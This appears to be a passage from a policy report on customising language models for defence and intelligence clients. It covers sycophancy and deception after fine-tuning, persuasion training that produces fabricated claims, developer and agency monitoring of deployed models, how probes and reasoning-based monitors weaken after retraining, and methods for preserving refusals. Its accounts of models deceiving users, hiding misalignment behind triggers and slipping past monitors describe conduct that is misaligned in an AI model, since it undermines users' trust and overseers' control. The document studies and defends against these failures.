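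The warm models' error rate rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, with rises of 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on general trivia. When the user's message included a wrong answer ("I think the answer is London"), the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was 12.1 points if the user also expressed an emotion.

Three checks make the result more convincing. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and maths, apart from one small model on one test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, errors ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than in the originals. The extra errors in the warm models therefore came from the friendly manner rather than from fine-tuning itself.

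Clients are unlikely to ask for a warm model for intelligence work, and the terse style that suits official work looks safe on this evidence. But a client could unintentionally reward something close to warmth, for instance by having the model trained on ratings from analysts who prefer answers that support their view. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of loop by training a model on its own conversations and its users' feedback. They report that the model became less honest when only 10 per cent of the simulated users were biased.

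Instructions can have the same effect without any training. Ibrahim's team found smaller and less consistent losses when they only told models to be warm. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) reports a much larger effect in two reasoning models with 32 billion weights. Under instructions that rewarded a false answer, usually by telling the model to please its user, the models asserted something they did not otherwise hold true in 50 and 67 per cent of test questions. Without such instructions, they gave in to a user's mistake 17 and 9 per cent of the time. An agency that instructs a model to "support the analyst's judgement" may therefore make it more likely to agree with the analyst's mistakes.

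### Why agreement harms an analyst

An analyst who asks a model to check a hunch wants evidence, and agreement is evidence only if the model agrees more readily with true hunches than with false ones. Let p be the chance that the hunch is right, a the rate at which the model agrees with right hunches, and b the rate at which it agrees with wrong ones. After the model agrees, the chance that the hunch is right is:

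pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Tang and Khanna's figures show that a model's agreement can be weak evidence. On questions that one of their models could not answer unaided, it accepted a correct suggestion 82 per cent of the time and a false one 58 per cent of the time. An analyst who was 50 per cent confident in a suggestion should therefore become only about 59 per cent confident when the model agrees. After training against deception, the same model accepted 30 per cent of correct suggestions and 4 per cent of false ones. It agreed much less often, but its agreement would now justify raising the analyst's confidence from 50 to 88 per cent.

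The model often can't answer intelligence questions unaided, so this is the case that matters. The harm also accumulates. If five analysts put the same mistaken theory to the same model and it agrees every time, their office may think it has five independent confirmations.

### Does fine-tuning teach models to lie?

Honesty apparently survives fine-tuning on accurate material. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on correct and incorrect answers about code, maths and medicine. On a test called DeceptionBench, the original model was deceptive 26.9 per cent of the time, while the versions trained on correct answers were deceptive 22.2 to 24.7 per cent of the time.

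Models trained on wrong answers were less honest than those trained on correct ones, as the work on emergent misalignment would suggest. One part of MASK gives the model facts privately and encourages it to tell the user a false story, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). On that part, the honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct maths and 34.3 after training on incorrect maths. For medicine, the scores were 55.1 after correct training and 38.0 after incorrect training.

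Hu's team also mixed small amounts of bad medical advice into ordinary instruction data. When 1 per cent of the data was bad, Qwen2.5 7B's honesty score fell by a quarter and Llama's by 8 per cent. Treating 1 per cent as a threshold would be a mistake, though.

Results on DeceptionBench followed no steady pattern. Llama was deceptive 25.7 per cent of the time with no bad data, 21.1 per cent when 5 per cent of the data was bad, and 30.6 per cent when 30 per cent was bad.

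### Secrets, cover stories and influence

If someone without clearance asks about a classified programme, a model that replies "I can't discuss that" is withholding information, but one that replies "there is no such programme" is lying. MASK penalises false statements but not omissions or evasions, so a discreet model can still get a full score.

Some official tasks require a model to be dishonest. A model that plays a cover role, for example, has to say false things to outsiders. The client wants this but doesn't want the model to deceive its own users or the inspectors who check it, so the training would have to teach the model whom it may deceive.

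No published experiment seems to test whether training a model to keep secrets or play cover roles makes it lie more elsewhere. Researchers have trained models to conceal things. For example, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes models that act on a belief about the user's gender but avoid mentioning it directly. But these models were built to study concealment, and the paper's description of them doesn't cover any effect on their general honesty.

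Tang and Khanna provide the nearest evidence, though they tested the reverse, whether honesty training weakens discretion. They trained two models to stop deceiving people, then gave them 30 harmless secrets to keep, such as a surprise for a friend. The original models kept 27 or 28. After a simple form of honesty training, both kept only 2. When the training also included practice in keeping secrets, adopting personas and following other legitimate instructions, and taught the models to note the pressure to deceive and resist it, they kept 28 and 25, and deception still fell to between 1 and 2.5 per cent. A model can therefore be both discreet and honest, but training that changes one trait may well change the other unless the developer protects both.

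The improvement was also easy to undo. Ten training steps on deceptive examples raised the rate of false agreement from 2.9 to 59.3 per cent in one model and from 6.8 to 78.6 per cent in the other. Those examples directly reversed the earlier training, and cover stories might not. Still, a contractor who adds even a little deceptive material should test the model's honesty again.

The evidence on influence work is better, and it is not encouraging. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of historical trials at London's Old Bailey. A model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for raising a simulated juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. Although nothing in the reward favoured lying, 100 training steps against a sceptical juror raised the number of invented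 claims from about one per trial to more than six.

The habit carried over to two tasks outside the training, selling a house viewing and giving nutrition advice. The models also got worse at recognising their own fabrications afterwards, so some of the false claims may have been errors rather than lies. But when the researchers trained the models to spot fabrications almost perfectly, the models still used dishonest tactics about as often.

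In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found a weaker effect when they trained two small models to win over simulated voters, shoppers and social media users. In the election task, the share of messages with disinformation rose from 5.7 to as much as 7.2 per cent for one model and from 5.1 to 6.4 per cent for the other, although both were instructed to stay truthful. In the social media task, the share nearly tripled for one model, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, but fell for the other.

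Both studies rewarded models for succeeding with an audience. An agency that trained a model on accurate leaflets written by its own staff might avoid the problem, while one that trained it on measured changes in opinion probably would not. Neither study tested whether a persuasive model also misleads the people it works for, which is what an agency would most need to know.

### The US "truth-seeking" requirement

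American agencies must now require a form of honesty in their contracts for language models. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for these models: truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. That December, the head of the White House budget office explained how to apply them (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*).

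The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". This covers accuracy and calibration fairly directly. It does not mention agreeing with users, though a model that endorses a user's mistake is hardly being truthful.

The rules apply to a purchased model no matter how the agency later modifies it. At a minimum, the agency must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a model, system or data card. It may also ask for scores on honesty tests and, if the vendor did not develop the model, details of any fine-tuning the vendor has done. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract.

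Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) notes that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had described the order as aimed mainly at diversity, equity and inclusion, but finds that the guidance reads more like ordinary terms for high-risk contracts. *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, criticises the guidance as "relatively limited" because it bans no model and mainly requires vendors to supply information. An agency could comply without running an honesty test of its own.

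The larger gap for military and intelligence versions is that the requirement does not bind national security systems, although Vought encourages their operators to follow it where practicable. A health agency's chatbot therefore has to meet a standard of truthfulness that a model on a classified network does not. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

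## What happens to monitoring and developer control in government systems?

Once Claude Gov runs on the Department of Defense's systems, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, block an answer or switch the model off. OpenAI says it keeps much more control over its models on classified networks, but the contract terms that might prove this are secret.

Fine-tuning makes this loss of visibility more serious. Dubiński and colleagues found that some fine-tuned models misbehave mainly when a request resembles their training examples. Tests before delivery can easily miss this behaviour. The evidence would then appear in records of real use, which the developer may never see if the model runs on a classified network.

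### What Anthropic can still see and do

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that look for harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Claude Gov has a "limited monitoring safeguard" that records risk scores for prompts but cannot intervene or affect the model's behaviour. Anthropic cannot read the scores.

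The court did not say who does read them. Someone has to, because a monitor that cannot block anything is useful only if a person follows up its alerts, and that is a lot of work. Suppose users send a million prompts, 100 of which break the rules, and the monitor flags 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. It would raise 10,089 alerts, only 90 of them for prompts that broke the rules. The reviewers would need clearance to read the prompts and enough knowledge of the missions to tell an unusual order from an unlawful one. Military text might also cause more false alarms. FitzGerald's team had a similar problem when violent content led their judge model to mark full answers as refusals.

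Anthropic's lack of access to prompts has already mattered. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he did not know, according to The Intercept. The Wall Street Journal had reported that US Central Command was using the company's models in the bombardment, including for "target identification". The military may well have a log that would show whether the tools were used in the airstrike, but Anthropic cannot look at it.

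Updates are slow for the same reason. A deployed Claude model is static, so if researchers discover a new way it misbehaves, the copy on the Department's network keeps the fault until the Department installs a replacement. This does help with accreditation, because staff use the same model the Department tested.

Anthropic's power to withdraw the model is only legal, and the events of 2026 showed that it may have little practical effect. Hegseth threatened to compel the company to supply Claude, and when he cut the company off, he announced that it would keep providing its services for up to six months. The government, by contrast, could remove Claude from its systems whenever it liked. The General Services Administration immediately suspended Anthropic's models on its shared platform, and the leaders of the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks against the company's tools.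 The Department of Defense gave itself 180 days to remove the company's tools.

Staff on site could make up for some of this. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, which allows it to support classified projects. But the California court said Anthropic's role in deployment was limited to providing the model to the Department or a main contractor.

These facts come largely from Anthropic's own evidence, and the company had an incentive to stress how little it controls, but they still look reliable. S&P Global reports that at a hearing in March, the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model. He also conceded that the government had no evidence that the company could update one without the Department's consent, though an audit was under way. By August the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could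 access deployed models.

### The appeal judges looked at the next version

The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government a month later, apparently without finding different facts about the installed model. Anthropic told the judges in April that it had no visibility into a deployed model and no technical means of controlling it, according to Axios' *Anthropic*. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude when it trains each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion.

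A developer that cannot change an installed model still decides how the next one will behave, and a client that wants to keep up has to adopt it. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) describes a commercial example. In November, users complained that Claude was sabotaging their machine learning research. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company doesn't degrade such answers while the model is running, but had "limited some AI research skills in training" when it made Fable 5.2, its newest public model. The users evidently had trouble telling whether they had met a deliberate limit, too much caution or an ordinary mistake, and military users could have the same trouble.

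However, this kind of control is slow, and the Department has a chance to catch it because it tests each new model and can keep the old one in the meantime. Under Secretary Michael had warned in his memo of a much quicker change, in which Anthropic might alter the model's behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The California court found nothing in the record to explain how Anthropic could do that, or why testing would fail to reveal hidden biases.

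At the hearing in May, two of the three appeal judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the vendor could be enough to justify the exclusion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

### What OpenAI says it has kept

OpenAI describes a very different arrangement. The Department can use its models only through the cloud, and OpenAI runs the safety stack and has "full discretion" over it. The company says that running and updating the classifiers lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its three red lines, which are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also says it will not supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training.

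| Hook | Claude Gov on the Department's systems | OpenAI's classified cloud, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Live classifiers | Record risk scores, cannot intervene | OpenAI runs and updates them |
| Logs | Anthropic cannot read the risk scores | Not specified |
| Developer's view of prompts | None | Not specified, though OpenAI says it can verify use |
| Updates | Anthropic trains a new model, the Department tests and installs it | OpenAI updates the classifiers; model updates not specified |
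| Withdrawal | No remote shutdown | OpenAI may end the contract if the Department breaks it |
| Staff on site | Anthropic's role is limited to supplying the model | Cleared engineers and safety researchers |

If this account is accurate, OpenAI has much stronger oversight than Anthropic. OpenAI made the comparison itself, complaining that other developers had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. The California court's findings about Claude Gov partly support that claim. Claude Gov keeps some trained behaviour, but its monitor cannot stop anything, and Anthropic relies on the contract alone to enforce its two bans.

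In an internal memo of 27 February, which The Information later published, Amodei called the "safety layer" in the OpenAI deal "safety theater" and said that much of what OpenAI and the Department were saying about these issues was lies. The memo is weak evidence on its own, because Amodei wrote it within hours of the Department saying it would cut ties with Anthropic, as a rival announced its own agreement, and the court quoted no technical argument from it.

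A better reason for caution is that OpenAI's promises about the safety stack appear only in the company's own words, while the contract extracts it published set out what the Department may do with the models. The contract's "System Oversight" section might confirm the promises, but the government redacted all of it. Judging by its title alone, the section could let OpenAI block requests or let the Department overrule the classifiers.

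A classifier may also fail to recognise the conduct it is meant to stop. A request to match two lists of names looks much the same whether the people on them are foreign agents or American protesters. The wording that OpenAI and the Department added to the agreement in March prohibits "deliberate" tracking of Americans, so the classifier would sometimes have to infer the user's intent.

The cloud-only rule is easier to verify, but it rules out less than OpenAI implies. It would keep the model out of a drone that has to fly without a connection, but it would not stop officers at a headquarters from using the model to help choose targets, as Central Command reportedly did with Claude.

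OpenAI's staff on site may not be overseers either. The Intercept found that under the February contract, the company's engineers help government employees install and use the system, including at combatant commands. They would learn a lot about how the military uses the model, but their job is to make it work, and the public text gives them no power to halt anything. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in warfare, told The Intercept that such close cooperation casts doubt on the contractual limits the companies say they have set.

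OpenAI's promise about "guardrails off" models is easy to meet. A model can have safety training and still refuse far less often than the public version, so a Mission Model could refuse very rarely without breaking the promise.

### The power to enforce is also the power to interfere

A filter that can block an illegal surveillance request can also block a lawful order, either by mistake or because the developer disapproves. Michael put this fear most strongly in his memo, writing that the Department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". On the evidence the California court reviewed, "hostile" was unfair, but a commander has good reason to worry that even a friendly supplier's filter will raise a false alarm during an attack.

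Anthropic's best defence against the charge of sabotage was that it had no control over the deployed model. But this lack of control also meant that its bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare depended on the Department keeping its word.

The appeal ruling weakens the position of any developer that wants to enforce its limits. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, explains why in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". A developer that runs a live filter and blocks a forbidden use arguably does both. Judge Henderson objected that, on this reading, a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation if it is willing and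 able to enforce contract terms that the Department considers unreasonably restrictive.

OpenAI appears more able to do that than Anthropic, because it says it can change its classifiers while the model is in service, but the Department still signed with OpenAI. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes", so the Department may expect few conflicts. Trust also seems to matter more than technical access. The California court found that "trust" was the only factor unique to Anthropic that the government still relied on.

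### Putting the hooks in other hands

Much of this conflict comes from giving the hooks to the vendor. An agency could hold them instead, since it can clear people to read the prompts, understands the missions, and can stop a model without asking a supplier. The Department also wants control for practical reasons. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* says the Department needs military AI systems that it can have modified and upgraded when necessary.

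The agency would be checking itself. Its staff would probably notice a clerk who used the model to look up a former partner, but they would be much less likely to report a surveillance programme that their own leaders had approved, the kind of use Anthropic was trying to prevent.

An inspector general, who audits an agency from within and reports to both Congress and the agency's head, is better placed for that. An inspector with the right clearance could examine Claude Gov's risk scores, or read OpenAI's "System Oversight" section, without making either public. But inspectors usually investigate after the event, so they cannot replace a live filter, and they can review only the records the agency has kept.

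Congress is further removed from these systems and depends on what the executive tells it, which can be very little, as the exclusion of Anthropic shows. The law required Hegseth to tell congressional committees what less intrusive measures he had considered. According to S&P Global, the government's lawyer admitted at the March hearing that Hegseth's letters did not do this.

The best arrangement may be to divide monitoring between the developer and the agency. The developer knows how its model fails, so it could write the classifier. The agency could run the classifier, overrule it in an emergency, and log every override for the inspector general to read. The developer could receive a count of alerts and overrides, without the classified text, and use it to decide whether to renew the contract. It would have no way to interrupt an operation. The counts would give the developer some rough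 evidence that the agency was keeping to the terms, but the agency would still control the machines that produce them.

A division like this would also partly answer an objection from Heidy Khlaaf. The 2025 contracts asked the four AI companies to forecast the risks of their own models for the Department. Khlaaf told The Intercept that relying on companies to report their own risks is a conflict of interest, and that independent assessment would serve the public better. An agency that had just bought a model and wanted to use it would also have a conflict.

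### Internal probes after retraining

Retraining should have little effect on filters that read only the prompt and the answer, because these filters do not depend on the model's weights. Probes are more fragile, because fine-tuning can change the internal state they read while the probes stay the same.

The best evidence is fairly encouraging, since the probes that Cao and colleagues fitted to the original models still picked out harmful requests after fine-tuning. But in the versions with weakened refusals, the separation between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38 per cent just before the model answered. A monitor that read the model at that point could therefore fail in the versions that most needed monitoring.

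Suppose harmless requests originally score 0 on average, harmful ones score 10, and the monitor raises an alarm at 5. If fine-tuning shrinks the gap to 38 per cent of its original size and leaves the harmless scores unchanged, the average harmful request now scores 3.8 and sets off no alarm. The two groups may still be easy to tell apart, and an alarm set near 2 might work well. But to find out that the scores had moved, the operator would have to run a set of known harmful and harmless requests through the new version.

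Shi and colleagues tested probes that detect unanswerable questions, and these also kept working after fine-tuning. An agency could use such a probe to warn an analyst that the model is probably making something up, even after fine-tuning has stopped it from answering "I don't know".

These results come from small open models, and most of Cao's runs trained only LoRA adapters, so heavier retraining might do more harm. The probes were also less reliable on requests from unfamiliar sources, and classified reports are likely to be very unfamiliar. Neither study tested a probe for deception, which an overseer might want most. A probe would also have to be fitted again for a replacement model from a new pre-training run, because the numbers in that model's internal state will mean different things. The developer could do this before delivery only if its own test requests resembled the client's.

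In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey set out the plans of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A client that retrains a model and runs it out of the developer's sight should presumably expect less from such tools, at least until someone has tested them on the retrained version.

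### Readable reasoning after retraining

Instruction-style training can almost eliminate a model's written reasoning, as it did when Cao and colleagues tried it on a small reasoning model. This was probably because the training examples went straight from question to answer, and the model learned to do the same. The result comes from one small model, but contractors often have data like this, since archives of finished intelligence reports contain conclusions and seldom show how the analysts reached them.

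An operator would at least notice if the model's reasoning disappeared. It would be worse if the model kept writing plausible reasoning that no longer revealed what a monitor was meant to detect. The models that Wei and colleagues trained to persuade are some cause for concern, because they became worse at recognising their own fabrications. If a model does not represent a claim as false, a monitor that searches its reasoning for a plan to deceive may find nothing, even if the model wrote that reasoning honestly.

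A tester could check whether customisation has made a model's reasoning less useful for monitoring by giving the base and customised versions the same tasks and comparing how often a monitor, using the reasoning alone, correctly judges whether the model cut a corner. The tasks could include some where the right answer is already known. Confirming that the reasoning is still there is not enough, because it may be present but less informative. On a classified network, the client would have to do much of this work itself. The reasoning repeats material from the prompt and is therefore just as secret, so a developer that cannot see the prompts cannot read the reasoning either.

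## What can be done during fine-tuning to keep alignment intact?

A customiser who wants to keep a model's refusals can usually keep most of them, often with little loss of task performance. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, trained a small model on 5,000 school maths problems, and its attack success rate (ASR) rose to 66.0 per cent. When they replayed 250 safety examples during the same training, the ASR was 0.5 per cent and the maths score was less than three points lower.

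The available methods act before, during or after training. They depend on whoever trains the model wanting the safeguards to survive, as an agency or its contractor usually does. Stopping someone who wants to remove the safeguards is a different and harder problem, because that person can skip the method. Even so, researchers often test these methods on "poisoned" data, ordinary examples with some harmful ones mixed in. Nobody is likely to poison an agency's data on purpose, but an archive that contains bomb-making manuals or working malware might have much the same effect.

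### Screening the examples

An ordinary content filter flags harmful text, so it misses examples that look harmless but weaken refusals. A better screen estimates how training on each example would change the weights.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, use two reference directions for this. To get a danger direction, d, they train a copy of the model on harmful answers and subtract the original weights from the new ones. They get a safety direction, s, in the same way from a copy trained to prefer safe answers. Then, for each example in the client's data, they compute the small update, u, that training on it would cause:

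risk = Σ (u · d − u · s)

The sum is over the weight matrices that a LoRA adapter changes, with every u, d and s scaled to length one. An example scores high if training on it would move the weights towards the harmful copy and away from the safe one.

To test the scores, the researchers sorted harmless examples into five groups of 1,000 and trained a separate model on each group. The table gives the resulting ASRs.

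| Model and data | Riskiest group | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Dolly | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 65.8% | 27.3% | 25.5% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3 32B, using scores from Qwen3 8B | 28.9% | 9.8% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The last row means a developer can save money by scoring the data on a small model before training a larger one. Scores carried over less well between model families. When Qwen was used to score the data for Llama, even training on the group rated safest produced an ASR of 28.0 per cent.

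These results look much better than those of Guo and colleagues, whose least conflicting Alpaca examples still left Llama 3.1 8B with an ASR above 50 per cent. This may be partly because Guo's team trained all the weights, while most of these runs used LoRA. Comparing each example with two finished training runs may also give a better ranking. But when the researchers computed the updates from a less suitable starting point, the ASR of the group ranked riskiest fell to 38.4 per cent, and the groups' ASRs no longer matched their ranking.

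The method requires at least two extra training runs and one gradient per example. The main experiments measured only safety, so they don't show how much useful training a client loses by discarding the risky examples. A government client could lose a lot. A client who wants less over-refusal needs helpful answers to requests the model used to refuse, and a good screen would probably rank many of those answers first for removal, given the damage they did in the *Safety Offset Learning* experiments.

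Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured both safety and usefulness in *GradShield*. Their method trains and tests the model, then screens the data only if the model fails. It scores each example by whether training on it would make the model more likely to begin its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" rather than "I". When they added 100 harmful examples to 1,000 dialogue summaries, ordinary training produced an attack success rate (ASR) of 98 per cent. Screening cut this to 1 per cent and left the summary score at 0.53. Screening did equally well against identity-shifting examples, where two content filters left ASRs of 29 and 53 per cent.

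Scoring takes about as long as one pass through the data, which adds 25 per cent to a four-pass run, and the developer then has to train the model again. When 90 per cent of the data was harmful, the ASR was still 95 per cent after one round of screening and 25 per cent after two. The method also depends on the safety test to reveal the problem, so it would miss a model that misbehaves only after a secret trigger.

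### Mixing in and replaying safety examples

The simplest precaution during training is to add examples to the client's data that pair harmful requests with refusals, but this does not always work. When 10 per cent of the maths data was harmful, Alssum's team used it to reduce the attack success rate (ASR) from 76.7 to 5.8 per cent, while the maths score fell from 22.4 to 21.4. In the GradShield tests, which used more explicit harmful examples, it reduced the ASR only from 98 to 93 per cent.

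Replay methods try to get more out of each safety example. They come from continual learning, the study of how to teach a model new tasks without losing old ones. The most reliable one that Alssum's team tried is dark experience replay (DER). Before fine-tuning, the developer runs harmful requests through the safe model and stores its logits, the raw scores it gives every possible next token. Training then minimises:

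L = L_client + λ × average of ‖f(x) − z‖²

L_client is the usual error on the client's examples. In the second term, x is a stored harmful request, z is the original model's logits for that request, and f(x) is the current model's logits. This term grows as the model's responses to harmful requests drift from the original model's, and λ sets its weight. The stored logits carry more information than a written refusal because they also record how unlikely each alternative was under the original model.

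The table shows results for Llama 2 7B after training on harmless data. The task scores are percentages of problems solved.

| Method | Maths: ASR | Maths: score | Code: ASR | Code: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8 | 46.4% | 20.7 |
| Replay stored logits (DER) | 0.5% | 22.0 | 0.5% | 18.9 |
| Correct updates that would worsen results on stored safety examples (A-GEM) | 0.9% | 22.6 | 0.4% | 20.7 |
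| Keep internal states near the original (LwF) | 2.7% | 20.4 | 4.3% | 18.9 |
| Penalise changes to weights important for safety (EWC) | 44.8% | 23.8 | 8.7% | 8.5 |
| Merge models after training (MagMax) | 16.0% | 22.8 | 9.3% | 14.6 |

Penalising changes to individual weights did badly on both safety and task performance. After maths training, the model still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests, and its coding score was less than half of what ordinary fine-tuning achieved. The other methods' results diverged once the training data contained harmful examples. When 10 per cent of the data was harmful, A-GEM's attack success rate on maths rose to 16.6 per cent, while LwF's stayed at 2.7 per cent. LwF's rate jumped to 55.6 per cent when the harmful share reached 20 per cent, whereas DER's was still 4.8 per cent at a 30 per cent share.

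DER also works with few stored examples. Cutting them from 250 to 50 raised the ASR only from 2.3 to 3.5 per cent on the poisoned maths data. A contractor may not have the developer's safety data, but it can collect its own harmful requests and record how the base version responds. To do this, it needs access to the logits, which a hosted service may not provide.

Training on maths did surprisingly large damage here, given that Cao and colleagues found it did almost none to most models. This may be because Alssum's team started from pretrained models and gave them safety training with 10,000 examples. Refusals in a commercial model are probably more robust, so a client may see less damage and less benefit.

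### Holding the first tokens in place

If refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of an answer, training that leaves those tokens alone should leave most refusals alone. Qi and colleagues built this idea into the training loss in 2024. For one example, the loss is:

L = −Σ (2/β_t) × ln σ( β_t × ln [ P_new(y_t) / P_old(y_t) ] )

The sum runs over the positions t in the desired answer, and y_t is the token at position t. P_new is the probability that the model in training gives this token, and P_old is the original model's probability for it, given the same request and earlier tokens. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β_t controls how strongly the loss keeps the model in training close to the original at position t. Qi's team set it to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for the rest.

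At the start, the new and old models give each token the same probability, and the loss has the same effect as ordinary fine-tuning. As the new model's probability for a token rises above the old model's, the pressure to raise it further is multiplied by 2/(1 + R^β), where R is P_new/P_old. If training has raised the probability of "Sure" from 0.01 to 0.40, R is 40, and the remaining pressure is 82 per cent of normal when β is 0.1, 27 per cent when it is 0.5, and about 0.1 per cent when it is 2. The model can therefore keep learning the body of the answer after the probabilities of its opening words have almost stopped changing.

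These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

| Training data | ASR, ordinary | ASR, constrained | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School maths | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |

The method needs only modest extra compute, because the developer just has to run the original model over the training data as well. With LoRA, the developer can do this by briefly switching off the adapter, so there is no need to store a second copy of the model. The maths row is a reason for caution, because the method lowered accuracy by more than four points there, even though fine-tuning without it had barely reduced safety.

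The constrained loss did much worse in a later test on newer models. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on maths data that was 10 per cent harmful. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the constrained loss left an attack success rate of 80.0 per cent, against 94.5 per cent for ordinary training. It also failed to improve maths accuracy, which was 56.6 per cent before training and 56.0 per cent after, while ordinary training raised it to 81.7 per cent.

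Their own method holds about 50 "safety tokens", such as "cannot" and "but", near their old probabilities throughout the answer and leaves other tokens mostly free. On the same data, it reached an ASR of 29.5 per cent and kept maths accuracy at 80.9 per cent. On Llama 3.1 8B, the ASR was zero. They had an interest in making the older method look bad, but unfavourable settings alone are unlikely to explain the older method's large collapse. Such protection may matter less with clean data, since even ordinary fine-tuning on harmless news stories raised Qwen's ASR only from 7 to 8 per cent.

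A developer can also make the base model's safety depend less on the opening words of its answers before anyone customises it. Qi's team trained Llama 2 on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. When they forced the trained model to begin with five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued that answer 2.8 per cent of the time, down from 42.1 per cent before the training. The model became slightly less helpful in general, but it lost less of its safety than the original did in later benign fine-tuning.

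### Naming the unwanted trait

Clients want to keep other alignment properties besides refusals, and inoculation prompting is aimed mainly at those. It's useful when the same training data teach the model something good and something bad.

In a simple example from *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it picked up both habits. They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, and removed it afterwards. This time the model answered in English, still often in capitals. They think the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general habits less.

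The same method works on emergent misalignment. When "You are a malicious, evil assistant" was placed before the training examples, models trained on insecure code still learned to write it but almost never became broadly misaligned. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, cite a result from MacDiarmid and others, who reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent by using inoculation in production reinforcement learning. These studies count misaligned answers, so they give no ASR. The method adds one sentence to each example. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, adds that the instructions that bring out the bad trait most strongly before training also suppress it best afterwards, so a developer can compare candidate instructions without training on each.

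The method is less promising for preserving refusals. Riché's team could not use it to suppress hate speech because the safety-trained model refused the instruction to produce hate speech. Inoculation against compliance would presumably fail in the same way on a model that refuses harmful requests whatever its instructions say.

Inoculation can also hide a trait rather than remove it. Tan's team found that various instructions still brought out misalignment in the inoculated models, including one telling the model that it writes secure code. They suggest that the "teaching" requests in Betley's experiments were an accidental inoculation, which would explain why Dubiński's team could later revive the misalignment with a remark about class materials. A contractor should therefore never inoculate with a phrase that will appear in real use every day, such as "the user is a cleared officer".

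Riché and colleagues replace the sentence with an adapter. They train one LoRA adapter to have the bad trait, attach it while a second adapter learns the client's task, and then discard the first. This method suppressed hate speech, which the sentence had failed to do, and left fewer hidden triggers, but it often reduced some of the wanted behaviour too. It also requires the contractor to build a deliberately bad adapter and keep it secure.

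No method works best in every case. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares five methods. Inoculation worked well in a model with 32 billion weights and less well in one with 7 billion. A general penalty for moving away from the original model prevented misalignment but also stopped the model from learning a task unlike anything it had done before. Mixing in ordinary helpful examples gave the best overall results, provided the researchers picked examples to which an aligned model assigns a much higher probability than a misaligned one does. They also had to leave out refusals, because refusals made the model's answers to general questions less coherent.

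### Repairing the model afterwards

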